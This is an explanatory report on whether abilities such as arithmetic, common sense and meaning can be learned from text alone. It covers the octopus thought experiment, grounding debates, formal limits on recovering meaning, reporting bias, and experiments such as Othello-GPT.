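# Claims that an ability cannot be learned from text, and how they fared

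## What the claims say and how language models are trained

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller tested whether GPT-2 could finish simple sums such as "Three plus five equals". GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. It got most of the sums wrong. Bender and Koller concluded that simple arithmetic was "beyond the current capability of GPT-2 and, we would argue, any pure LM" (quoted in the 2020 essay *To Dissect an Octopus*). A "pure" LM is a language model that has learned only from text prediction. The same year, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reported that GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, reliably added two-digit numbers.

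Since about 2019, scholars and engineers have made many claims that systems trained on text could never do arithmetic, grasp how objects behave, make plans or follow what other people believe, because these abilities need some contact with the world. Anyone who forecasts AI has to decide which abilities to prepare for, and a claim that an ability is out of reach is a reason not to prepare for it. Bowman (2021) warns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that when such a claim is wrong, people fail to plan for systems that then arrive.

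### From predicting words to answering questions

Take the words "So long and thanks for". A language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In the example that Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook, work through, "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer string. If it picked "all", the next round gives "the" 0.77 and "your" 0.17. Whatever a language model writes comes out of this loop. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common scheme cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness".)

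The probabilities come from training. The network reads a stretch of real text and gives its probabilities for the next token. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually followed. If the text went on with "all", the penalty is −ln 0.44, or about 0.8, and if it went on with "that", the penalty is −ln 0.08, or about 2.5. The program then shifts the network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and goes on to the next token. One model that Jurafsky and Martin mention, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

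To guess well, a network has to learn usage, but some guesses seem to require more. One of the textbook's sample sentences is "The square root of 4 is", where the missing word is "2". Another lists roses, dahlias and peonies, and the missing word is "flowers". A network that gets continuations like these right, including in sentences it never saw in training, has learned something about numbers and flowers, or at least about how people write about them. Most of the disagreement is over how much those two kinds of knowledge differ.

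After this first stage, a network continues the text it is given and may not answer it. When someone asked an early GPT model to translate "The small dog" into French, it produced "The small dog crossed the road." Engineers fix this with post-training, which is all the training after the first stage. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into three stages. Post-training begins with more next-word prediction, on a collection of instructions paired with suitable responses. Next, people or other models compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the preferred one more likely. The preferred answer may still be bad, because it only has to be judged better than the other. In one pair from a published dataset, the question is whether ketchup counts as a smoothie. The rejected answer is "Yes", and the chosen one falsely states that Americans call all bottled foods smoothies.

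The last stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on problems with answers that a program can check. For example, the model might have to work out how many cups of seed Herman needs if he feeds the birds half a cup every morning and another half every afternoon from December to February. If the model works through the problem and arrives at the correct answer, 90, training makes that way of working more likely in future, even if nobody ever wrote those steps down. So a model can learn habits at this stage that it did not copy from a human author, which complicates the question of whether an ability "came from text".

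Many of the strongest models also take in images, sound or video. Xie and Alanwar (2026) explain in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* that most such systems turn a picture, a recording or even a robot's movements into tokens and pass them to the network that handles the words. The model can then associate the word "kettle" with a shape as well as with other words. If such a model passes a test, its success doesn't show whether text alone would have been enough.

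### Form, grounding and text-only models

Form is the observable side of language, such as letters on a page, without what it refers to or what its author intended. It is all that a network gets during next-word prediction on text. Grounding is a link between words and things outside language, through the senses, through action or through a situation that speaker and listener share. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a system without grounding to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every entry leads only to further entries. Bender and Koller's own image was an octopus eavesdropping on an undersea cable. (Linguists also use "grounding" for the way people in conversation check that they have understood each other, as when someone asked to pass the box replies "Which one?" That sense plays no part in the claims discussed here.)

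A text-only model is trained without images, sound or robot data. It may still have had post-training on text tasks, so the term is broader than Bender and Koller's "pure LM". The difference matters because human ratings carry a signal about whether communication succeeded that raw text lacks, as Cheng and Cotterell point out in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026). If a model with post-training does something that supposedly can't be learned from form alone, a defender of the claim can fairly reply that the model had more than form to learn from. Bowman allowed for this reply in 2021, when he argued that the argument from form supports no strong prediction about models trained mainly, but not exclusively, to predict text. But the assistants people use have been through post-training, so a forecaster learns little about them from a claim that covers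 only pure language models.

### Three strengths of claim

The claim "Language models cannot add" can mean three things. It can be a report on present models, for example that GPT-2 failed when given some sums. It can mean that models will keep failing until engineers add a missing ingredient, such as a calculator or pictures of groups of objects. Or it can be an in-principle claim that no amount of text or computing could ever produce the ability.

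Each kind of claim depends on different evidence. If the test was sound, the report on GPT-2 stays true whatever later models do. The claim about a missing ingredient fails once a model succeeds without that ingredient. An in-principle claim is much easier to refute, since one text-only model that can add would disprove it, but no number of failures can prove it, because the next model might succeed. Bender and Koller's remark about arithmetic contains both a report ("the current capability of GPT-2") and an in-principle claim ("any pure LM"). GPT-2's wrong answers are good evidence for the report but very weak evidence for the in-principle claim, which has to rest on the argument about form.

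Writers often shift from one reading of a claim to another, and Bowman collected cases. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that reading-comprehension systems did much worse when a simple program added misleading material to the passages. The best system in their study scored 39 and 50 out of 100 on two sets of altered passages. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69 and 77, but in 2020 an award-winning paper still cited the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Another paper, from 2021, cited Bender and Koller as having shown that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, and then proposed a new training technique as a remedy. The model still learned from form alone under that technique, so the technique can't help if the in-principle claim is right.

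Even careful reports on "present" models tend to be about old ones. Bowman sampled ten conference papers from 2021 that analysed pretrained language models, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019. Five covered only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a closely related model that researchers could have analysed with much the same tools, got 96% right.

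In-principle claims are still appearing. In August 2026 Cheng and Cotterell proved an upper limit on how often any system can recover what a speaker meant from the utterance alone, however much text it was trained on. The limit gets tighter the more the meaning depends on context. In their example, borrowed from Wittgenstein, a builder shouts "Slab!" and means "Bring me the stone slab", which the word alone doesn't make clear. No future model can exceed the limit where the theorem's assumptions hold, but its scope is narrower than the paper's title suggests. "Context" here means everything apart from the current utterance, including the earlier conversation. A person handed the word "Slab!" on a slip of paper would face the same limit, and a model that has read the whole conversation already has part of the context. The theorem gives no reason to expect that a text-trained model will fail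 at arithmetic.

### Doing a task and understanding it

Bender and Koller's main thesis was about meaning, and arithmetic was only an illustration. Bowman accepts the thesis on definitions that make meaning a relation between language and something outside it, but he points out that it implies little about behaviour. A translation program might build a rich internal model of the world from language alone and consult it for every sentence. On these definitions, it would translate without meaning even if its translations were perfect.

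Koller did make a prediction about behaviour. In the conference's online discussion, quoted in *To Dissect an Octopus*, he wrote that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a system that had learned only from form. As the essay observes, this is a weak prediction. It says that the system would fail some test, but doesn't identify the test or give a date. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument makes no prediction about behaviour. Searle held that a machine following rules would not be thinking even if nobody could tell its behaviour from a person's, so no test result could count for or against him.

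The verdicts in this report are based on what each claim predicted about behaviour, because a forecaster can check behaviour and the harm a system might do depends on it. They leave open the real question of whether a model that adds correctly also understands addition. Keller and Eisenmann call the wider issue highly disputed.

A model's behaviour can also mislead. GPT-2's training rewarded it for continuing web pages plausibly, which is not the same as correctly. When the linguist Allyson Ettinger asked BERT to fill the gap in "A robin is not a ___", its top two guesses were "robin" and "bird". That looks like a failure to grasp the word "not". *To Dissect an Octopus* suggests, more charitably, that people seldom write down the obvious (the phrase "pigs fly" is probably more common than "pigs walk"), so a good imitator of text will often write false statements. On that reading, the model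 may have the knowledge even though the prompt failed to bring it out. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, further training or more computing time, and a failure after very little of it is weak evidence of inability.

Successes can be just as hard to interpret. At a symposium in 2015, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped to propose a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." She had a point, because researchers later found flaws that made the test easier than its designers had hoped. But if a critic gives that answer every time a system passes a test, no test result can count against the critic's claim.

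### The five verdicts

Each prediction gets one of five verdicts. The examples are invented.

- Refuted: a text-only model does it. A critic writes that no system trained on text could set a decent crossword, and then one does.
- Overtaken: only models trained on more than text do it. Text-only models can't work out from a written description which of two knots will slip, but a model that has also trained on videos of knots can.
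- Disputed: researchers contest the tests. A model picks out the funnier of two jokes 95% of the time, and then somebody finds the jokes, with their ratings, in its training data.
- Standing: models still fail. No model can read a bread recipe and predict better than a coin toss whether the loaf will rise.
- Untestable: the claim predicted no observable failure. A philosopher grants that a model may write flawless letters of condolence and maintains that it will never mean them.

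The verdicts apply to predictions, so an accurate report that some model failed on some date doesn't need one. "Standing" covers only the models tried so far, not what is possible in principle. A claim marked "overtaken" may still be right about text, which may matter a good deal to a linguist, but for a forecaster the ability has still arrived.

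## The argument that form alone cannot yield meaning

In Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, published in 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits alone in a room full of rule books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters, copies out the reply the rules prescribe and passes it back. The replies read as if a Chinese speaker had written them. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and that a computer running a program understands no more than the room does.

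Harnad's symbol grounding problem (1990) grew out of Searle's Chinese Room, but Coelho Mollo and Millière explain in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that the two men asked different questions. Searle asked whether a machine could understand, while Harnad asked how the symbols inside a machine could be about anything without a human to interpret them. The machine can only get from one symbol to another, like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Harnad was writing about programs that follow hand-written rules. He thought the problem could be solved, and proposed connecting the programs' symbols to neural networks that learn to recognise objects from sensory input.

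Thirty years later the same worry came back, aimed at neural networks, because the new ones received nothing but text. Julian Michael's essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the dispute to a blog post, a response to it and a sprawling Twitter discussion in 2018. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, then gave the argument its best-known form. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.)

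### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation, a set of pairs (e, i) that each join an expression e to a communicative intent i, which is something a speaker can use e to get across. The relation is written M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of intents. Understanding an expression means working back from e to i.

Listeners work out a speaker's intent by combining the expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same across contexts, with what they know about the speaker and the situation. For example, someone who hears that a photographer asked for "a Napoleon" has to infer that this means a pose with one hand inside the coat. An intent can be about a window that needs opening, a bank account or an imaginary world, but it is always about something other than language.

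In the thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate islands and chat over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He can't see the islands and knows no English, but he is very good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time he can predict how B will answer each of A's messages. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A himself.

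At first this works. A and B mostly exchanged small talk about their days, and to keep that going O only has to produce messages that hang together. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. He may have noticed that these words turn up in the same places as "nail" and "mango", and that B often answered such messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes that whoever wrote the reply meant something by it. Finally a bear chases A, who has nothing but a few sticks and begs for help in making a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about. (Two shorter thought experiments, about Java programs and photographs, make the same point.)

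The argument has four steps:

1. Meaning links form to something outside language.
2. Text prediction gives a system only form.
3. A system can't learn what its training data leave out, so it doesn't learn meaning.
4. A system that hasn't learned meaning will fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

The last step turns a thesis about meaning into a prediction about behaviour. Searle had made no such prediction, so the verdict on his argument is "untestable". But Bender and Koller wrote that O's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who knows what the words are about, which engineers can check, at least in principle.

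### Does meaning need a link to the world?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that words get their meaning from the things they refer to. "Justice" has no object to point at, and people can think about an aphid-sized accordion although none exists. Even "postage stamp" isn't tied to one kind of object. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or stamps that people buy and track entirely online, and everyone would still recognise them as stamps, because people pay for them to get letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the meaning of "postage stamp" lies mostly in its conceptual role, which is how the concept connects to others such as payment, letter and delivery. On this view, O already has part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks the part about what coconuts look like, much as a person who has never heard of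 H₂O lacks part of the meaning of "water".

These examples are strong evidence against the idea that a word's meaning is the object it refers to, but weaker evidence against Bender and Koller's own definition, since a speaker can have communicative intents about an imaginary accordion. The two sides' main disagreement is over whether connections among concepts are enough for meaning. Bender and Koller think they are not, because a network of connections that a system could extract from text would be a kind of deep syntax and would leave out the core function of language, which is to convey intents.

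Coelho Mollo and Millière also think connections are not enough, but for a different reason. Indefinitely many networks of concepts could be coherent, so something else has to make one of them about this world. They distinguish five things that researchers have called grounding and argue that four of them, including the kind Harnad recommended, only tie one representation to another. If a system links the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog, one can still ask what makes the image an image of dogs.

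In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) object to treating "understanding" as one thing. Suppose someone staggers towards an entrance with a heavy load and calls out "door!" One listener can use the word correctly in sentences, another can point to the door, and a third sees that the caller wants it opened. A fourth misses the hint about the door but sees that the caller needs help and takes the load. Each of them understands something, but under Bender and Koller's definition, only grasping the speaker's intent counts as understanding.

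Much of this is a dispute about definitions, which settles little about behaviour. The next two steps are more substantial because they concern what a learner can get from text.

### What text carries about the world

Bender and Koller describe the islanders' messages as a projection of their intents into linguistic form, so they don't claim that text is unrelated to the world. People can often identify an object from its shadow, which is also a projection, so the question is how much a learner could reconstruct from the messages. Bender and Koller call the task hopeless for anyone who can't form and test guesses about what the speakers intend.

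Piantadosi and Hill reply that scientists routinely infer hidden causes from their effects. Measurements of the moon's movement can support a theory of gravity because gravity produced the movement. Similarly, text holds clues to human concepts because those concepts produced it. Piantadosi and Hill also point out that researchers studying dynamical systems can sometimes recover the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one changing quantity. This result shows that intuition is an unreliable guide to what a learner could recover from limited data, though it doesn't show that text contains enough information to recover human concepts.

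Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, a guide for teaching the debate, develops the comparison with astronomy. Astronomers couldn't experiment on planets, and Kepler worked largely from Tycho Brahe's existing observations. A practically infinite number of theories fit any set of observations, so the octopus would need a way to choose between them, such as preferring simple ones. Guerzhoy also asks students whether the octopus might start from constants such as π, which turn up in conversations about physics and mathematics and have the same value under water. This seems promising for mathematics. The analogy with astronomy is weaker for coconuts, because astronomers could see that they were studying moving lights in the sky, whereas the octopus would have to discover that the messages are about objects at all.

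The argument also depends on what O gets to read. He overheard two people chatting, but a language model reads encyclopaedias, repair manuals and discussions of which rope is best. Sahlgren and Carlsson ask what would happen if O had also tapped a transatlantic internet cable for twenty years. They concede that he still couldn't recognise a bear if he met one, or perform a backflip on request, but they see no reason why he couldn't describe bears accurately or suggest a sensible use for sticks. Bender and Koller had tried to answer this objection in advance by saying that the amount of form is irrelevant, since O may listen for as long as he likes. But listening to the same two people for longer would not give O a description of a coconut if neither ever wrote one.

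Sahlgren and Carlsson's most general argument is that if meanings affect what people write, a model can learn those effects. Communication would be impossible if meanings had no such effects. The argument is persuasive for subjects people regularly write about, but less so for facts that have left no trace in existing text and would matter only to a question nobody has asked before.

Some experimental evidence suggests that models pick up the structure of things they have never perceived. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and an image model does the same for pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière report an experiment in which the computer scientist Anders Søgaard and two colleagues compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 models trained only on images. A simple formula called a linear mapping could convert one kind of list into the other, and the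 match was better for larger models. So the text-only models had arranged their words in roughly the way that the image models arranged their pictures. Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that this doesn't amount to reference, because some mapping can easily be found between almost any two sets of things. But a forecast of a model's behaviour doesn't depend on reference, because the model can use the arrangement to give right answers if the arrangement is right.

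Bender and Koller's evidence comes from children. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it, and English-learning infants learned the sound distinctions of Mandarin from short sessions with a live speaker but not from Mandarin television or radio. This is good evidence about how children learn, but it supports few conclusions about a language model that reads trillions of words. The model's training differs from a childhood in so many ways that a child's failure to learn need not mean the model will fail too.

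Coelho Mollo and Millière go further than the other critics and argue that text-trained models can be connected to the world through people. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can still refer to it because their words trace back through books and teachers to someone who handled it. On this view, a language model's words trace back to the world in the same way. A defender of the original argument could answer that a person who reads about uranium already knows from experience what metal and heat are, while a model has no such experience to build on.

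They add a requirement that next-word prediction may not meet. An internal state represents something only if it can also misrepresent it, so the state must have the function of being accurate. They think training on human ratings can provide this function when raters reward answers for being true. If they are right, the assistants people use may have grounded representations, while a pure language model is a more doubtful case. They also say that grounding alone wouldn't amount to understanding.

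They also doubt that cameras and robot bodies would make a fundamental difference. In their thought experiment, implants record everything that millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network has far more information than a language model, but it too learns from records that other beings made and never interacts with the world directly. On this account, text and video differ in how much information they carry about the world, and the claim that text carries too little has to be argued separately for each ability.

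### What the theorems prove

Two groups have tried to replace the octopus thought experiment with a mathematical argument. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) started from the fact that programmers often write assertions, lines stating that two expressions have the same value. Assertions are text, but they carry information about what the code does. Merrill and colleagues asked how much a learner could work out from an unlimited supply of them. Their imaginary learner has an oracle that correctly answers any question of the form "do these two expressions have the same value in this context?" For each expression, the learner has to use finitely many questions to work out a representation, and these representations must always show whether two expressions are equal.

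The learner succeeds if every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as "2+6" does. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until the oracle confirms that one of them equals the expression, then uses that string's position in the order to represent the value. Two expressions then get the same number exactly when they have the same value.

If values can vary with context, the learner can fail. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programming languages, each with its own secret number m, which may be infinite. A program in one of these languages tests whether a number n is less than m. The learner must decide whether this test always has the same value as "True". Suppose it asks about n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and gets yes each time. The test is always true if m is infinite, but m might be 1,000,001, which would make the test false for every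 n from 1,000,001 onward. After any finite number of yes answers, the learner still can't tell whether the test becomes false at some larger n.

The proof is sound, but under its standard, a single mistake on one enormous number counts as total failure. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has a maximum, the learner can find m quickly by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for numbers up to a million. A learner who could watch the programs run would face the same obstacle as one limited to text, because it would find out only whether each n it tried was below m, which the oracle already told it. Merrill and colleagues think a similar result probably holds for natural language but say they have not proved one.

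Cheng and Cotterell allow for errors and ask how often a listener could be right. Their limit follows from a standard result called Fano's inequality. Let M be the meaning that the speaker intends, U the utterance, and |M| the number of possible meanings. H(M|U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains once the listener has the utterance, measured in bits. (One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and all logarithms here are to base 2.)

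Suppose the listener guesses a meaning and is right with probability p. Somebody then reveals the truth in two stages. The first stage is whether the guess was right. On average this takes at most H₂(p) bits, where H₂(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). If the guess was wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, the second stage is which of the other |M| − 1 meanings was the true one, and this takes at most log(|M| − 1) bits. The two stages together remove all the listener's remaining uncertainty, so that uncertainty can't have been greater than their sum:

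H(M|U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) log(|M| − 1)

Rearranging this gives the limit on the probability of a correct guess:

p ≤ 1 − (H(M|U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1)

A language model works with numbers computed from the utterance. Computing them can't add information about the speaker that the utterance didn't contain.

Suppose a builder's shout could have five meanings, and that one bit of uncertainty remains after a listener has heard it. Then log(|M| − 1) is log 4, or 2, and the limit becomes p ≤ 1 − (1 − H₂(p))/2. The largest p that satisfies this, found numerically, is about 0.829, so no listener, human or machine, can be right more than about 83% of the time. The true limit may be lower. If the remaining bit comes from two equally likely meanings, even the best guesser is right only half the time.

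The implications for language models depend on where the uncertainty comes from. Cheng and Cotterell split it into the ambiguity that remains even when the listener knows the context and the ambiguity that context would clear up. They take the first part to be small because people mostly understand each other. So nearly all of the limit comes from withholding the context, but a model can normally read part of that context, the earlier conversation. When the words settle what the speaker means, as in "What is three plus five?", H(M|U) is zero and the formula permits p = 1, so there is no limit.

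In one experiment, Cheng and Cotterell used Mandarin, whose speakers often drop a pronoun when the listener can supply it. They took about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, about a fifth of them with a dropped pronoun, and tried to recover the right pronoun, out of twelve, from language models' internal representations of a single line. Under the theorem, accuracy could reach at most about 93%. Reading off the pronoun where there was one and guessing "I" everywhere else scored 85%, and the models did little better, including those also trained on images. The limit concerns what one message contains, so it is the same however the listener learned the language, and it would apply equally to a robot with a body. The theorem therefore does not support the view that a system needs to have seen coconuts to talk about them.

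### From missing meaning to failed tests

Bender and Koller expect failures because people constantly come up with new things to say about their changing lives. They argue that a system without meaning could keep up only by memorising infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, which is impossible.

This assumes that a system must either grasp meaning, in their sense, or memorise. But a system can also learn a rule, and a short rule can cover infinitely many unseen cases. For example, someone could learn the usual method for adding numbers on paper as a procedure for shuffling digits, without knowing that digits have anything to do with quantities, and still get every sum right. Guerzhoy treats the success of language models at addition as evidence that Bender and Koller underestimated what a learner can build out of form. Piantadosi and Hill's conceptual roles weaken the argument in the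 same way. A system could use a network of connections among "rope", "coconut" and "catapult" to compose a sensible reply to a message it has never seen, whether or not that network counts as meaning.

Bender and Koller thought that O could respond to the coconut catapult with only a vague compliment. By 2023 Coelho Mollo and Millière had observed that language models often gave plausible answers when asked how to build one. This refutes the prediction as a claim about text-only models, although nobody in the thought experiment tests whether the catapult works.

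The general prediction is that some sufficiently sensitive test would expose the system. This is as open-ended as Koller's remark about unrestricted communication, so the verdict is "untestable" until somebody names a test.

### The translation test

Bender and Koller wrote that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if translation systems that learn without translated sentences became as accurate as supervised ones, which learn from sentences paired with human translations. Researchers had begun to build the unsupervised systems by 2018. Each trains on separate collections of text in two languages and has to learn which expressions correspond.

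*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the GPT-3 paper, appeared the same year and included a comparison. It used a standard score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. From English into French, the best supervised system scored 45.6, and the best system that had learned from separate piles scored 37.5. From German into English the scores were 40.2 and 35.2. So in 2020 the unsupervised systems were good but not equal to the supervised ones. GPT-3, which nobody had designed as a translator, scored 40.6 from German into English, slightly above the supervised system, but only 32.6 from English into French. (About 93% of the words in its training data were English, which may be why it wrote better English than French.)

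GPT-3's result in translating into English resembles the one Bender and Koller described, but it doesn't meet their conditions. The prompt contained several dozen example translations and, more importantly, web text incidentally includes a lot of translated material, such as bilingual pages and phrase books. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the training data of PaLM, a language model Google announced in 2022, and found more than 30 million translated pairs in at least 44 languages. When they trained small models without this material, translation got substantially worse, though the effect shrank as the models grew. Newer models are trained on even more of the web, so their translation skill can't settle the matter either, and the verdict is "disputed".

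Even a clear success might not have settled the question. Bender and Koller wrote that if unsupervised translation did catch up, a "perhaps surprising consequence" of their argument would be that accurate translation doesn't require a system to understand either language. That reply preserves their thesis about meaning but undermines their forecast, because if a system can translate accurately without understanding, its lack of understanding is no reason to expect it to translate badly.

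## The argument that most knowledge is never written down

People can doubt that text is enough to learn from without holding any theory of meaning, usually because they think it leaves out too much. Their argument has three premises: people learn most of what they know through their senses, writers leave out what everyone knows, and a learner who has only the writing can't infer what is missing. If all three are true, a text-only model will lack much of what a small child knows, however well it handles words. The argument is about amounts of information, so researchers can test parts of it by measurement and experiment.

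### How much a child sees

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, put numbers on the premise about the senses in a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 megabytes a second, so the total is

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 20,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes.

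A large language model at the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. Reading that much would take a person 170,000 years at eight hours a day, but the child has taken in more than 50 times as many bytes. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world.

In a more recent version, the gap has almost gone. According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, LeCun now puts both the text on the internet and the child's total at about 10¹⁴ bytes. The text figure rose fivefold, but the bigger change was a tenfold fall in the figure for the eyes. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) reproduces the earlier sum, which assumed that two million nerve fibres each carry ten bytes a second. The newer total implies about one byte a second per fibre. Some other estimates put the optic nerves at 1 to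 10 megabits a second, which would leave the child level with the text or behind it.

Whichever figure is right, bytes are a poor measure of knowledge. At the 2024 rate, a child who stares at a bedroom wall for an hour takes in 72 gigabytes, as much as tens of thousands of novels. Fridman made a similar objection in the interview, saying that language is already highly compressed. LeCun replied that the world is much richer than anything language can express. He has also argued that repetition in video is useful, because a system that learns by prediction needs patterns to predict. But he told Fridman that he and his colleagues had spent about ten years training systems to fill in missing parts of images and video, and called the results "essentially a complete failure". He now favours systems that predict an abstract summary of a scene. The method may have been at fault, but the failures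 show that a large supply of bytes does not guarantee that a system will learn much.

In *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025) go further than Fridman, arguing that a vocabulary stores discoveries that earlier speakers made. Few people could invent number words, but almost everyone can learn them. People who never learn any struggle to keep track of exact quantities, even when they live among people who count.

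People blind from birth are a harder case for the bandwidth argument, since they receive none of the visual data in LeCun's calculation and still grow up to reason and make plans. A commenter on the forum post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any such comparison should include blind and deafblind people, and should also count the images that the leading models train on. Blind people are good evidence that a learner can do without the optic nerve's 10¹⁵ bytes, but weak evidence that text alone is enough, because they also touch and move things, and most of them hear. Talk also leaves gaps in their knowledge. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) cites research in which blind people's beliefs about the usual colours of animals reflected the poor information in what sighted people say.

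### What writers leave out

Reporting bias is the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, measured it in about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. The text described people as late about fifteen times as often as on time. It mentioned plane crashes more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although in 2006 the United States had 83 plane crashes and more than 100,000 motorcycle crashes. A program that treated these frequencies as real-world rates would give a strange picture of daily life. Cyc, an early database of common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people it had on record from that time were.

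The bias arises because people try to be informative when they talk, so they mention that a man has one leg but not that he has two. Gordon and Van Durme suspect that people almost never write down some of the most basic facts, such as that solid objects keep their shape or that nobody can grab something out of reach.

Pictures don't automatically fill the gap if people leave the obvious out of captions too. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) gives the example of a photograph of a boy throwing a ball. Hardly anyone writing a caption for it would add that the ball will then fall.

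### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Tacit knowledge is harder to write down than facts that writers leave out as obvious, such as that people have two legs, because it includes know-how that people can't fully express even when they try. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to say how. In an earlier book, Polanyi worked out that to stay upright at a given lean, cyclists must keep the sharpness of their turn inversely proportional to the square of their speed. Cyclists follow this rule without knowing it, and nobody could learn to ride by reading it.

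The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used this kind of observation to argue against artificial intelligence in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). The programs of the day worked from facts and rules that people had written out. Dreyfus argued that everyday skill can't take that form, because every rule needs further rules about when it applies. A rule for keeping a polite distance from other people, for example, would need exceptions for lifts, crowded trains and funerals, and each exception would need exceptions of its own. People manage without such a list because they have bodies, needs and an upbringing that give them a feel for what matters in a situation.

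Dreyfus's argument is strong against hand-written rules, whatever one thinks of his forecasts. It is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples without anyone stating the rule. Whether they can learn a skill from text depends on whether the text contains enough traces of it. Cyclists can't explain how they balance, but they write that a bicycle wobbles when it goes too slowly, and coaches write down what beginners get wrong. How much a network can learn from such traces probably varies a lot between skills. Predicting this correctly matters most for skills such as laboratory work, where a wrong forecast could be dangerous.

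### Can a learner fill in what is missing?

The premise about inference is the weakest of the three, and some of the evidence against it comes from Gordon and Van Durme themselves. They point out that people reveal what they take for granted. For example, "Both my legs hurt" implies that a person normally has two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break.

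Colours provide a simple test. In Google's collection of scanned books, "green banana" is much more common than "yellow banana", and RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, ranked green as the most likely colour for most bananas. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik and colleagues, 2021) concluded that text-only models are "inherently limited because of reporting bias". *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) gave larger models the same test. On objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, counting phrases in books gave the right answer 44% of the time, and GPT-2 was right 40% of the time. GPT-3 got 82% and PaLM 81% after seeing five worked examples. Both had trained on text alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models may have learned the colours from longer passages that state them outright, but even then the information was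 in the text.

A cleaner experiment uses data that certainly never includes the missing information. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move has to trap some of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the other colour. A game record lists the squares where players put their discs, but not the flips. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in such lists. It had no access to the rules or a picture of the board, and the lists used an arbitrary token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move.

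One version learned from about 140,000 championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01% of the time. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%.

They then looked for the board inside the network by training a probe, a small separate network, to work out from Othello-GPT's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% when they probed an untrained network. Next they adjusted the internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and let Othello-GPT continue from there. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board,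 its new predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The edit worked even for boards that could never arise in a real game, so Othello-GPT was evidently using its internal board to choose moves.

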